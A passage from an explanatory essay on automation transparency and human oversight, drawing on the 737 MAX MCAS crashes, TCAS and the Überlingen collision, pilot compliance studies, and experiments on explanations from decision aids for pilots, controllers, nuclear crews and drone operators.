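| 22–37 | Second activation, which the captain reverses | 2.3 |
| 38 | Crew probably move the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 43 | Third activation has no effect | 2.3 |
| About 191 | Crew have restored electric trim and use it briefly | 2.3 |
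| 201–206 | Fourth activation | 1.0 |

The stabilizer had been at 4.6 before the first activation, so the crew cut off the motor with the aircraft still badly out of trim. The aircraft was also flying very fast, because the engines stayed near take-off power. The false reading had interrupted the commands that normally adjust the thrust, and the only sign was a display that still read "ARM" instead of "N1". Both pilots pulled hard on the column. The first officer tried to trim by hand but reported that it was not working, probably because the air pressing on the stabilizer at that speed made the wheel too stiff to turn.

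About two minutes after the cutout, the crew checked the cause of an earlier warning light, and the captain read out "Left Alpha Vane", another name for the left angle-of-attack vane. Having the name of the faulty part did not show them how to raise the nose. Less than half a minute later they restored electric trim, contrary to the FAA's instructions, probably because they could not trim by hand. They used it for only two brief nose-up movements. MCAS activated five seconds after the second movement, and the recorders stopped 23 seconds after that.

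Despite many other warnings in the cockpit, the crew knew enough to identify the trim as the problem and disconnect it within 38 seconds of the first MCAS activation, and the cutout worked. But they seem not to have understood the order in which to act. A pilot who knows that MCAS stops while he is trimming and for five seconds afterward can hold the trim switch until the column feels light before cutting off the motor. He also has a reason to leave the flaps extended, and to slow down before trimming by hand. It is uncertain whether this crew could have used that knowledge under such pressure.

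Investigators disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report lists only MCAS activation as the probable cause. The NTSB (2023) objected that the report gave too little attention to human performance.

### Pilots as the backup for a system they had not heard of

Skraaning and colleagues write that Boeing wrongly presumed MCAS was a fail-safe function that would never require human intervention. The NTSB, however, found that Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer without good reason, and was counting on pilots to correct it.

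Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavy and noticed the nose dropping. The test did not include a faulty vane, so the stick shaker did not activate and the airspeed and altitude readings did not disagree. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem readily, trim against it at once and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

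On that basis, Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries less strict safety requirements. Boeing had therefore justified the lower standard partly by assuming that pilots who did not know MCAS existed would respond quickly. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and the NTSB criticised the guidance for giving manufacturers no clear direction on how to account for several simultaneous alerts.

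None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots. Its findings show that Boeing had tested a much easier problem than the one the crews faced. The board said in a press release that it was not analysing the accident pilots' actions, so its findings do not settle whether those pilots should have done better.

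Skraaning and colleagues use electronic stability control in cars to show that invisible automation can be safe. It corrects a vehicle's movement silently and saves thousands of lives a year. The important difference from MCAS is that drivers are not expected to diagnose a fault in stability control and switch it off within seconds. Skraaning and colleagues call the MAX a cautionary case, not a refutation of invisible automation, and suggest that MCAS might have been safe with several sensors that had to agree, better maintenance and a less confusing cockpit. Before hiding a function, a designer could consider what would happen if it failed and nobody responded. If the result would be dangerous, the function needs a safer design, or operators who know about it and have practised dealing with its failure.

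### Would an explanation have prevented the crashes?

In a talk on explanation and AI, the computer scientist William Clancey (2019) said that adding "an explanation module" would not have prevented the crashes. Clancey, whose first publication was about MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that could explain its conclusions, argued that explanation had to be part of the design of the whole system, including the people and their work. He blamed inadequate methods of design, certification and training, and recommended simulating how people would use a system before building it. He did not analyse the accidents in the talk, but the Ethiopian flight supports his claim, since its crew knew which system to disconnect and still crashed.

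The wording of an explanation would also have mattered. "Trimming nose down because angle of attack is too high" would have accurately described what MCAS was doing. But it would also have seemed to confirm the stick shaker's false stall warning, because both relied on the same vane, and a crew that believed it might have hesitated to raise the nose. To expose the error, a message would have had to report that the two vanes disagreed. A computer that can detect this disagreement can also respond by stopping MCAS, which is faster and safer than asking the pilots to do so.

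| Change | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Message that the vanes disagree | Would probably have led engineers to the faulty vane the night before | Little help in the air, since the checklist for this alert required no action |
| Light showing that MCAS is active | Might have directed the crew to the trim instead of the airspeed checklist | Little help, since the crew identified the trim without it |
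| Training in how MCAS works | Could have led the crew to use the cutout switches or leave the flaps out | Could have taught the crew to leave the flaps out, or to trim fully and slow down before using the switches |
| Second sensor that has to agree | MCAS would not have activated | MCAS would not have activated |

Boeing had considered a different light from the one in the table. Boeing's light would have come on only if MCAS failed, so it might have stayed off on both flights, because MCAS was working as designed with a false input.

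Clancey's claim is too broad to fit the Lion Air crash, because a message could have reached the engineers before the flight. KNKT identified nine contributing factors. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), it concluded that Boeing was the catalyst but that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. More than one change might therefore have prevented it.

The second sensor is still the strongest remedy in the table, because it does not depend on anyone noticing or remembering anything. Suppose each vane gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. False readings could then trigger MCAS on one flight in 100,000 if it used one vane, but on only one in 10 billion if it needed both to agree and their faults were independent. MCAS would be unavailable whenever either vane was wrong, on about two flights in 100,000, but this would matter only if the aircraft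 also approached a stall on one of those flights. Real faults are not fully independent, since the same weather or maintenance mistake can affect both vanes, but the benefit is still likely to be large.

A second sensor would not have prevented the stick shaker warning or the false airspeed readings, so both crews would still have had a serious problem to diagnose. The NTSB recommended tools that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts occur together. It compared the MAX accidents with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes or find the right procedure. Pilots in that position need a diagnosis that leads to an action, and explaining each alarm separately could make their task harder.

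### The redesign and the new training

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months after the second crash. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both vanes agree, and only once in response to a false reading. It also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The last two changes protect the aircraft if both vanes are wrong in the same way. Boeing told KNKT that the "AOA DISAGREE" alert would be available before the aircraft returned to service.

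When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to complete simulator training that covered MCAS, a runaway stabilizer, false angle-of-attack readings and trimming by hand. The training remains useful even if MCAS never activates wrongly again, because a faulty angle-of-attack vane can still produce a false stall warning and unreliable airspeed. Since the redesign, pilots also need to know that MCAS is off when the vanes disagree, and that the aircraft will then handle differently close to a stall.

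## Collision warnings and diversion advice in the cockpit

Nearly every airline pilot has trained on the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), whereas 737 MAX pilots first flew with MCAS without having heard of it. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS II issues an instruction to climb or descend. It gives no reason, and pilots have about five seconds to start complying. Someone choosing an airport for an emergency landing may have several minutes, which is enough time to read why a computer recommends a particular one.

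### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. According to an FAA booklet, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest. For two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, that time is 40 seconds.

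Pilots first hear a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", which warns them to look for the other aircraft. They should not leave their assigned altitude because of this warning alone. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), such as "Climb, climb", and shows the vertical speed to aim for. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate their orders:

1. The first unit to identify a threat chooses up or down from the positions and movements of the two aircraft.
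2. Once a second, it sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite direction.
3. The second unit checks for such a message before choosing, and complies with it.
4. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

The designers assumed that pilots would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Reaching the usual 1,500 feet per minute from level flight takes another three seconds. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends at that rate, they gain 50 feet of vertical separation every second. If only one crew responds, they gain 25 feet, and if both aircraft descend at the same rate, they gain nothing. A pilot who spends four seconds reading an explanation therefore gives up about 100 feet, which is a lot given that the FAA's studies found that most conflicts needed a change of less than 300 feet.

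The FAA tells pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) even if it contradicts a controller. They may decline if the manoeuvre would be unsafe, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but they then take responsibility for the separation. TCAS can be wrong, and a pilot has no quick way to tell which advisories are bad. Safety studies predicted that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but cut the total by more than 90%.

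Prompt obedience is a much better policy for TCAS than for Patriot, provided that pilots have learned beforehand why it matters. Patriot crews had similarly little time, but obeying a wrong classification killed people, whereas obeying a needless resolution advisory usually just moves an aircraft a few hundred feet. The FAA traces many problems with TCAS to misunderstandings of how it works, and wants pilots to study its alert thresholds and limits in a classroom as well as practise in a simulator.

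### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, describes the sequence of events almost second by second.

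| Seconds from the first RA | Event |
|---|---|
| −14 | Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic" |
| −7 | Controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 0 | Tupolev pilot starts down; TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 2 | Boeing pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 3 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out the order to climb; the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
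| 7 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 14 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 23 | Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 28 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 36 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev crew noticed the collision warning system's order to climb. The copilot, who had no duties on that flight, drew attention to it within three seconds. Three seconds later, the pilot flying pulled back on the column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed the column forward again, following the controller rather than the automated system.

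The controller had also given a reason, "I have crossing traffic", and TCAS had not. But a similar reason from TCAS, such as "Climb: aircraft at your altitude", would have been little help. The crew already knew this, since they had been discussing the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute, and an aircraft at the same altitude is as good a reason to descend as to climb.

The Tupolev crew needed to know that the Boeing might be under orders to descend, and that an RA overrides a controller. Following the controller was correct until the RA, but dangerous afterward because the controller did not know what TCAS had ordered. Controllers usually learn of an RA only when a pilot reports it, and the Boeing crew's report came 13 seconds before the collision. If the Tupolev had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Boeing would have passed roughly 700 feet below it, even without the second order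 to descend faster.

A message such as "Climb: other aircraft told to descend" would have supplied the missing fact and might have settled the argument in the cockpit. Pilots who understand the coordination can infer nearly as much from the word "climb". This inference can be wrong, because the other aircraft may have no TCAS or may not have received an order. A pilot should still obey in that case, since TCAS bases the direction on the other aircraft's actual movements.

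The rules had not made the priority clear. BFU found that the regulations and instructions from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. All the Tupolev's pilots had taken TCAS training between October 2000 and January 2001, so more training on the same rules might not have helped. BFU also blamed the controller's late recognition of the conflict and a Swiss air traffic company's years-long practice of letting one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

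People in the industry already knew about the danger. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, described an earlier case in which a controller's instruction contradicted an RA, and urged all crews to follow RAs. The collision happened while the bulletin was being prepared. In Japan in 2001, two aircraft had nearly collided after pilots manoeuvred against an RA.

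Engineers later changed TCAS so that it depends less on both crews obeying. According to *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, the previous version could fail to reverse an order when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet vertically. Version 7.1 detects that one crew is not complying and reverses the complying crew's order, so in a case like Überlingen, the Boeing crew could have heard "Climb, climb NOW".

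### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

Version 7.1 also corrected a badly worded instruction. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" required pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute, and they had to read the right figure from an instrument. In as many as 23 recorded cases a year, pilots increased the rate instead. IFALPA points out that this was the only RA whose spoken words did not make the manoeuvre clear, and that it accounted for up to two-thirds of all RAs.

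The new order is "Level off, level off", and it always means a vertical speed of zero. It gives no more explanation than the old order did, but pilots can act on it without interpreting anything. A drawback is that some aircraft now level off hundreds of feet before their assigned altitude, and the FAA warned controllers to expect more of these unexpected level-offs.

New aircraft flying in the European Union had to have version 7.1 from March 2012, and older ones by December 2015. Researchers could then examine how pilots responded to the new wording.

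### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 first RAs, or about one for every 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years, which leaves little chance to learn from experience.

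For orders that lasted at least eight seconds, they compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the speed required. The table combines their results for levelling off from a climb and from a descent. The remaining responses were too weak or too strong.

| Order | Followed after 8 seconds | Opposite after 8 seconds | Followed after 12 seconds | Opposite after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 18% | 21% | 16% |
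| Descend | 25% | 6% | 31% | 6% |
| Level off | 43% | 42% | 63% | 19% |
| All assessed orders | 38% | 34% | 55% | 17% |

The figures for "Level off" suggest that clear wording does not guarantee a prompt response, but they cannot show whether the new wording is better than the old, because every aircraft was assumed to have version 7.1. Many of the responses classified as opposite after eight seconds may have been late, since the share fell by more than half in the next four seconds. The 12-second figures also leave out orders that ended sooner, so they do not cover exactly the same events as the eight-second figures.

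The eight-second test is also strict, because a pilot who is descending when the order to climb arrives may respond correctly and still not reach the required rate in time. The researchers could not time each order exactly either, since radar data arrived every four seconds. They therefore tried a second method that allowed for reaction time and the aircraft's starting speed. FlightGlobal reports that even with this generous margin, about half of pilots did not reach the required rate after an order to climb or descend.

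Radar cannot show why a pilot failed to comply. Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance even at high altitude, although many people had assumed that pilots ignore RAs at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business pilots. The FAA's booklet, written about a decade earlier, describes responses in the wrong direction as "now rarely reported". Both findings could be right, because a pilot may not report a mistake that radar would reveal.

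Inadequate practice is one likely reason pilots do not follow resolution advisories (RAs). *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots trained for the less common RAs, such as a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30% of the time. About 5% of pilots involved in events where an RA was not followed reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation also mentions reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of later scrutiny. Explaining why TCAS selected a climb would do little to reduce that reluctance or fear.

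*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports a simulator experiment in which airline pilots flew in busy traffic arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth and were urged to use their best judgement. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the duration of a resolution advisory, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Extra information on the traffic display had no significant effect, while a training programme was effective.

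Pritchett and Fleming also tested automatic execution of RAs. Automatic execution increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the percentage of time in compliance when the RA was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. That RA may look especially wrong to pilots because they first have to move towards the other aircraft's altitude. If pilots can still intervene, they need an explanation in advance even when RAs are executed automatically.

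### A system that flies the aircraft itself

The F-16 fighter has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. It compares the predicted flight path with a digital terrain map, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn and could not use an explanation.

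In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied why test pilots trusted the system. The pilots trusted it because it rarely activated when it was not needed, its manoeuvre resembled what a pilot would have done, and training let them see for themselves that it was reliable. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots, who also generally trusted the system, partly because of reports that it had saved lives.

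These pilots did not need a message with each activation, because the system has only one reason to pull up. If it pulls up far from any ground, a pilot can suspect a fault at once. The display also shows a pair of markers that warn the pilot when an activation is approaching. Ho and colleagues noted that pilots might change how they fly in response to this cue. The warning can help them avoid an unwanted pull-up, but it could also encourage them to fly closer to the limit.

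The F-16 studies measured pilots' attitudes but did not compare pilots who received different explanations. NASA ran such a comparison with a system that gives advice and leaves people more time to consider it.

### Choosing an airport with the reasons on screen

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) tested an emergency landing planner designed for a future ground operator who would help several aircraft at once. The planner weighed factors such as weather, runway length, crosswind, terrain and the number of people living under the approach. Twelve airline pilots played the operator and had to divert six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios.

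Every pilot worked with three versions of the planner. In all three, they could look up the weather and airport charts themselves.

| Version | What the pilot saw |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Recommended airport and runway, approach and distance |
| Value | The same, plus the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt |
| Logic | The same as Value, plus reasons relating to the route, approach and landing |

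The best available landing had an 80–100% chance of success for half the aircraft and only a 40–65% chance for the others. The researchers varied the order of the versions so that practice would not favour any one of them.

Trust rose significantly with the amount of information, and was lowest with Baseline and highest with Logic. Pilots also consulted the weather information or charts behind fewer recommendations, down from 62–65% with Baseline to 28–44% with the other two versions. But Sadler and colleagues found no significant difference between Value and Logic in how often pilots checked or looked at other airports. Most of the change in behaviour seems to have come from the single number that Value added, although 12 pilots are too few to show that the written reasons had no effect.

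Displaying the chance of success changed when pilots looked for alternatives. With Baseline, they explored other options for about 73% of aircraft, whether the landing was risky or not. With the chance of success displayed, they did so for 37–38% of the safer landings and 76–78% of the risky ones. Concentrating on the risky landings would be a sensible use of limited time if risk were a sign of bad advice, but the planner had already found the best of the poor options.

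Transparency had no statistically significant effect on how often pilots agreed with the planner, although the paper's abstract reports that agreement increased with transparency. Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations, depending on the version and the risk, and agreed less often about risky landings. One pilot afterwards suggested that the planner should use a method that was effectively the one it already used, so the explanations had not made its method clear to him.

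More importantly, the experiment did not test whether pilots would accept wrong advice. Each recommendation was the best available by the planner's calculation, so a pilot who accepted every one would have had a perfect score. The study found no significant reduction in needless overrides when pilots received explanations, an important result for highly reliable systems, but it cannot show whether explanations help pilots recognise a bad recommendation.

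The reduction in checking could therefore be good or bad. Suppose the planner made 100,000 recommendations, of which 100 were wrong, and pilots checked wrong ones as often as right ones. If the share they checked fell from 63% to 36%, they would save 27,000 checks but examine 27 fewer of the wrong recommendations. To find out whether explanations help pilots check the right cases, researchers would have to include some errors in their tests, such as the planner treating a closed runway as open.

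### When air traffic controllers want reasons

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues asked eight licensed air traffic controllers when they would want explanations from an AI system. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which the system detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They then considered 11 goals they might have.

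| Goal or situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Explaining a decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Understanding why similar conflicts received different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Learning from the system | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the system | 4 of 8 |
| Deciding whether to trust a new system | 3 of 8, two of them only on demand |
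| Acting on advice they already agree with | 1 of 8, only on demand |

Controllers mostly wanted explanations for work they could do after the traffic had passed. They tended to rank reports and conversations with supervisors as their least important goals and safety as the most important, although the differences were not statistically significant. Strong demand for explanations in a task therefore does not mean that explanations matter most there.

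Surprisingly, only half wanted a reason when they disagreed with the system, even though a reason could then reveal something they had missed. One controller thought an explanation could completely change a decision. Another would already have rejected the advice and seen no need to read further. Several who doubted a new system expected to doubt its explanations too. They were all answering questions about an imaginary tool, and they may be wrong about what would help them.

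Earlier prototype experiments give little reason to think that more information is better. Fennedy and colleagues cite two studies in which controllers preferred a version without explanations. In MAHALO, a European project, the amount of explanation had no main effect on controllers' workload or acceptance of advice.

The controllers' interest in reports also calls for caution, because two of them liked the idea that AI could write an account that protected them. An investigator needs an accurate record of what the system calculated and what the controller did, and a persuasive defence written afterwards could hide the cause of an error.

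In guidance from March 2024, quoted by Fennedy and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates operational explainability, for the people who use an AI system, from development explainability, for designers and auditors. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing".

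Under this definition, a correct reason can still be a poor explanation if it arrives too late to use. Controllers suggested a "Why?" button and short messages that they could switch off during busy periods, with fuller explanations available when they replayed the traffic later. One controller wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert, while there was still time to choose a different solution.

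## Simulator experiments with nuclear crews and drone operators

NASA's diversion experiment gave pilots only sound advice, so it could not show whether reasons help people recognise bad advice. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have deliberately included wrong advice in a task where students choose drones and other uninhabited vehicles for search missions. Experiments with professionals are rarer, but three have tested transparency with licensed crews in nuclear power plant simulators.

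### Licensed crews in a simulated control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report all three experiments. They used full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant and its control room. Two of the experiments concerned automation that works on single components or small groups of them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, define the five kinds:

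- Interlocks prevent certain actions in situations that are critical to safety.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within set operating values.
- Protections keep it within values that are critical to safety.
- Programs switch a group of components on or off in a fixed order.

Such automation can confuse operators when it is hidden. If an operator tries to start a pump and nothing happens, the pump may have failed or an interlock may be keeping it from starting. A display of active interlocks lets the operator quickly see which. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that both experiments appear to confirm the benefits of transparency for component-level automation. Designers expect those benefits to include better understanding, more appropriate trust and more effective reliance.

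In the remaining experiment, a computer agent carried out the operating procedures itself and had its own displays, and transparency did not bring the same benefits. It appears to be a 2009 experiment at HAMMLAB, a simulator laboratory in Halden, Norway. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power and did basic monitoring while everything worked normally, but the crew had to help when something failed. The crew had never worked with automation that took active control of the whole plant.

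Skraaning and Jamieson offer two explanations for what went wrong. The first is that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks, and their later report with Joe cites the 2009 experiment as evidence of this. The second, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) summarise it in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, is that making a whole work system transparent can change people's roles, the division of tasks and teamwork, with unexpected effects on performance. A light beside a pump changes none of these, but a crew with a new set of agent displays has to decide who watches the displays and who watches the plant.

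Both accounts are plausible, but the experiments differed in more than the kind of automation. The agent was unfamiliar, and its information was on separate displays. The 2009 experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. Any of these could have hidden a benefit. A cleaner test would give crews time to get used to the agent, then show its reasons to only some of them.

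Transparency may also have had less to improve than the researchers expected. They looked for moments when crews lost track of the plant while automation ran it. A process expert pressed a button when the crew seemed to have lost track, and the researchers also used performance and awareness measures, video, simulator logs and interviews. They narrowed the data to 17 probable cases and had experts examine each one. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected loss of performance did not occur.

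The result for the agent matters because new plant automation is becoming more like it. Skraaning and colleagues describe computer-based procedures, under development at Idaho National Laboratory, that keep track of the current step, do calculations and check that the operator has the correct component. Designers can't assume that a principle that worked for interlocks will also work for these procedures.

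### Purpose, reasoning and projected outcome

Most recent experiments use displays based on the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The model divides information about an automated agent into three levels.

| Level | What the operator sees | Invented example |
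|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose and proposed action | "Send drone 2 to search the harbour" |
| 2 | Reasoning | "It uses less fuel than drone 1 and is harder to detect" |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | "It should arrive in 14 minutes, but fog may delay it" |

The levels are cumulative, so a Level 3 display normally includes Levels 1 and 2. Only Level 2 explains the decision in the narrow sense of giving a reason for it. A signaller who wants to know which train ARS will send next mainly needs Level 1.

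Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the attempts to validate the model and found the evidence "fickle". Task performance did not always improve with each transparency level as predicted. Effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to some kinds of workload. Trust rose convincingly in some data but only in particular blocks of trials in others, and the few effects on situation awareness were small. Skraaning and colleagues suggest adding a control group with no transparency so that researchers could measure the levels' combined effect.

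They also found that designers did not agree on what belongs at each level. Some displays repeated the same information at two levels, and even interfaces from the laboratory that promoted the model were inconsistent. If "Level 2" means different things in two experiments, their results cannot together confirm a claim about Level 2. Each experiment can still be informative, but only about the displays it tested.

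### Choosing a vehicle with good and bad advice

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared two displays and two levels of automation reliability. The 193 participants were students and other local people, about 21 years old on average. Each completed 120 missions and chose between two vehicles in every mission.

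The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The weight of each factor varied by mission, so time might count for 20% and the other two for 40% each. Thunderstorms and other conditions could change a vehicle's scores, but only if they lay on its path. An aid called the Recommender used these factors to propose one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B, but it sometimes left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. Participants had 60 seconds to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

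The Recommender was 90% reliable for about half the participants and 65% reliable for the others. Within each group, half had a medium-transparency display, which compared the Recommender's final scores for the two vehicles. The other half had a high-transparency display, which also showed the conditions the Recommender had factored in and how much each had raised or lowered the scores. If the Recommender had left out a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph, and a participant could find the error by comparing the graph with the map.

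| Measure | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

The hit rate is roughly the share of correct advice that people accept. It rose even though people decided faster, so the extra information seems to have made the advice easier to check, which is how an explanation can make checking worthwhile. Gegoff and colleagues think their icons and graphs helped, because most earlier studies had used text. Trust varied with reliability but not with transparency. It was 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable aid and 2.30 for the less reliable one.

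Higher transparency improved the hit rate more with the less reliable aid. At medium transparency, participants had fewer hits with the 65% aid than with the 90% aid, but at high transparency there was no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevents the disuse that unreliable automation causes.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because a hit required participants both to choose Plan A correctly and to judge the accuracy of the information correctly. Someone who accepted a good plan but overlooked a harmless miscalculation did not score a hit, even though they had not rejected any good advice. The fuller display made miscalculations easier to find, so part of the improvement may come from better judgements about the information rather than from less disuse.

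### What happened when the advice was wrong

Across the two aids, participants with the fuller, more transparent display did not differ significantly from the others in their correct rejection rate, the share of wrong advice that people reject. Reliability had no significant main effect on this rate either, and the interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant (p = .12).

The finding about misuse rests on a comparison that the researchers planned in advance. Among participants given high transparency, those with the 90% reliable aid rejected 65% of wrong advice, and those with the 65% reliable aid rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues report a p-value of .02, which appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .04. With medium transparency, reliability made no significant difference.

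A direct test of the interaction between transparency and reliability gave no clear evidence that reliability mattered more with high transparency. With the 90% reliable aid, people rejected 67% of wrong advice with medium transparency and 65% with high. The fuller display did not measurably cause misuse, but it didn't prevent it either. People still accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations, even with high transparency, when the evidence was on their screens.

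These percentages are also based on few errors. With the 90% aid, the Recommender's information was accurate on 108 of a participant's 120 missions, so at most 12 had a wrong plan. One decision could therefore change a person's correct rejection rate by eight percentage points or more.

Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the display less closely when they expected the aid to be right. This fits theories of monitoring in which people look more at information they expect to be useful. But the researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether participants failed to look or looked and did not understand. The difference matters because a better graph might help someone who misread the old one, but not someone who never looks.

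### Better discrimination and mere readiness to agree

People can accept more good advice without getting any better at judging it. Someone who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and catches no errors. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology and engineering, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad, *d′*, from the general tendency to accept or reject, *c*:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

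*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of correct advice accepted, and *F* is the share of wrong advice accepted. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d′* means the operator is better at telling correct advice from wrong, and a lower *c* means the operator accepts advice more readily.

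Suppose two operators supervise a system that makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions.

| Operator | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* | *c* | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 84% | 16% | about 2 | 0 | 16,000 |
| Trusting | 98% | 50% | about 2 | about −1 | 2,048 |

The two operators are equally good at telling correct automated decisions from incorrect ones, but the trusting operator makes 13,986 fewer needless overrides and misses 34 more errors. The trusting operator therefore does better unless a missed error is more than about 410 times as bad as a needless override.

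When a system is highly reliable, an explanation can therefore improve results just by making operators more likely to accept the system's advice, though by this measure removing the operator would improve results more. An organisation that employs someone to catch errors needs explanations that help that person tell correct advice from incorrect advice, especially when the advice is wrong.

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues measured both quantities. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 100 vehicle missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency, and had up to 25 seconds per mission. The aid was right 75% of the time.

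| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Readiness to agree (*c*) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

With high transparency, students were better at telling good advice from bad, and also more willing to accept advice in general. They chose the right vehicle on about 86.5% of missions, up from 82.5%, and nearly all of that improvement came from accepting more good advice. They had scored about 83% in practice missions without the aid, so the aid may have helped very little until they could see its reasoning.

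This experiment also illustrates the complaint about the SAT levels. Tatasciore and colleagues classify information about how the aid made its calculations as Level 2, but in the 2023 experiment Gegoff and colleagues treated it as part of what Level 3 adds. Both papers say the displays they tested only "broadly" correspond to the model.

### Telling people how confident the aid is

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. If people check carefully when the aid is unsure, the labels could direct their attention to the advice most likely to be wrong.

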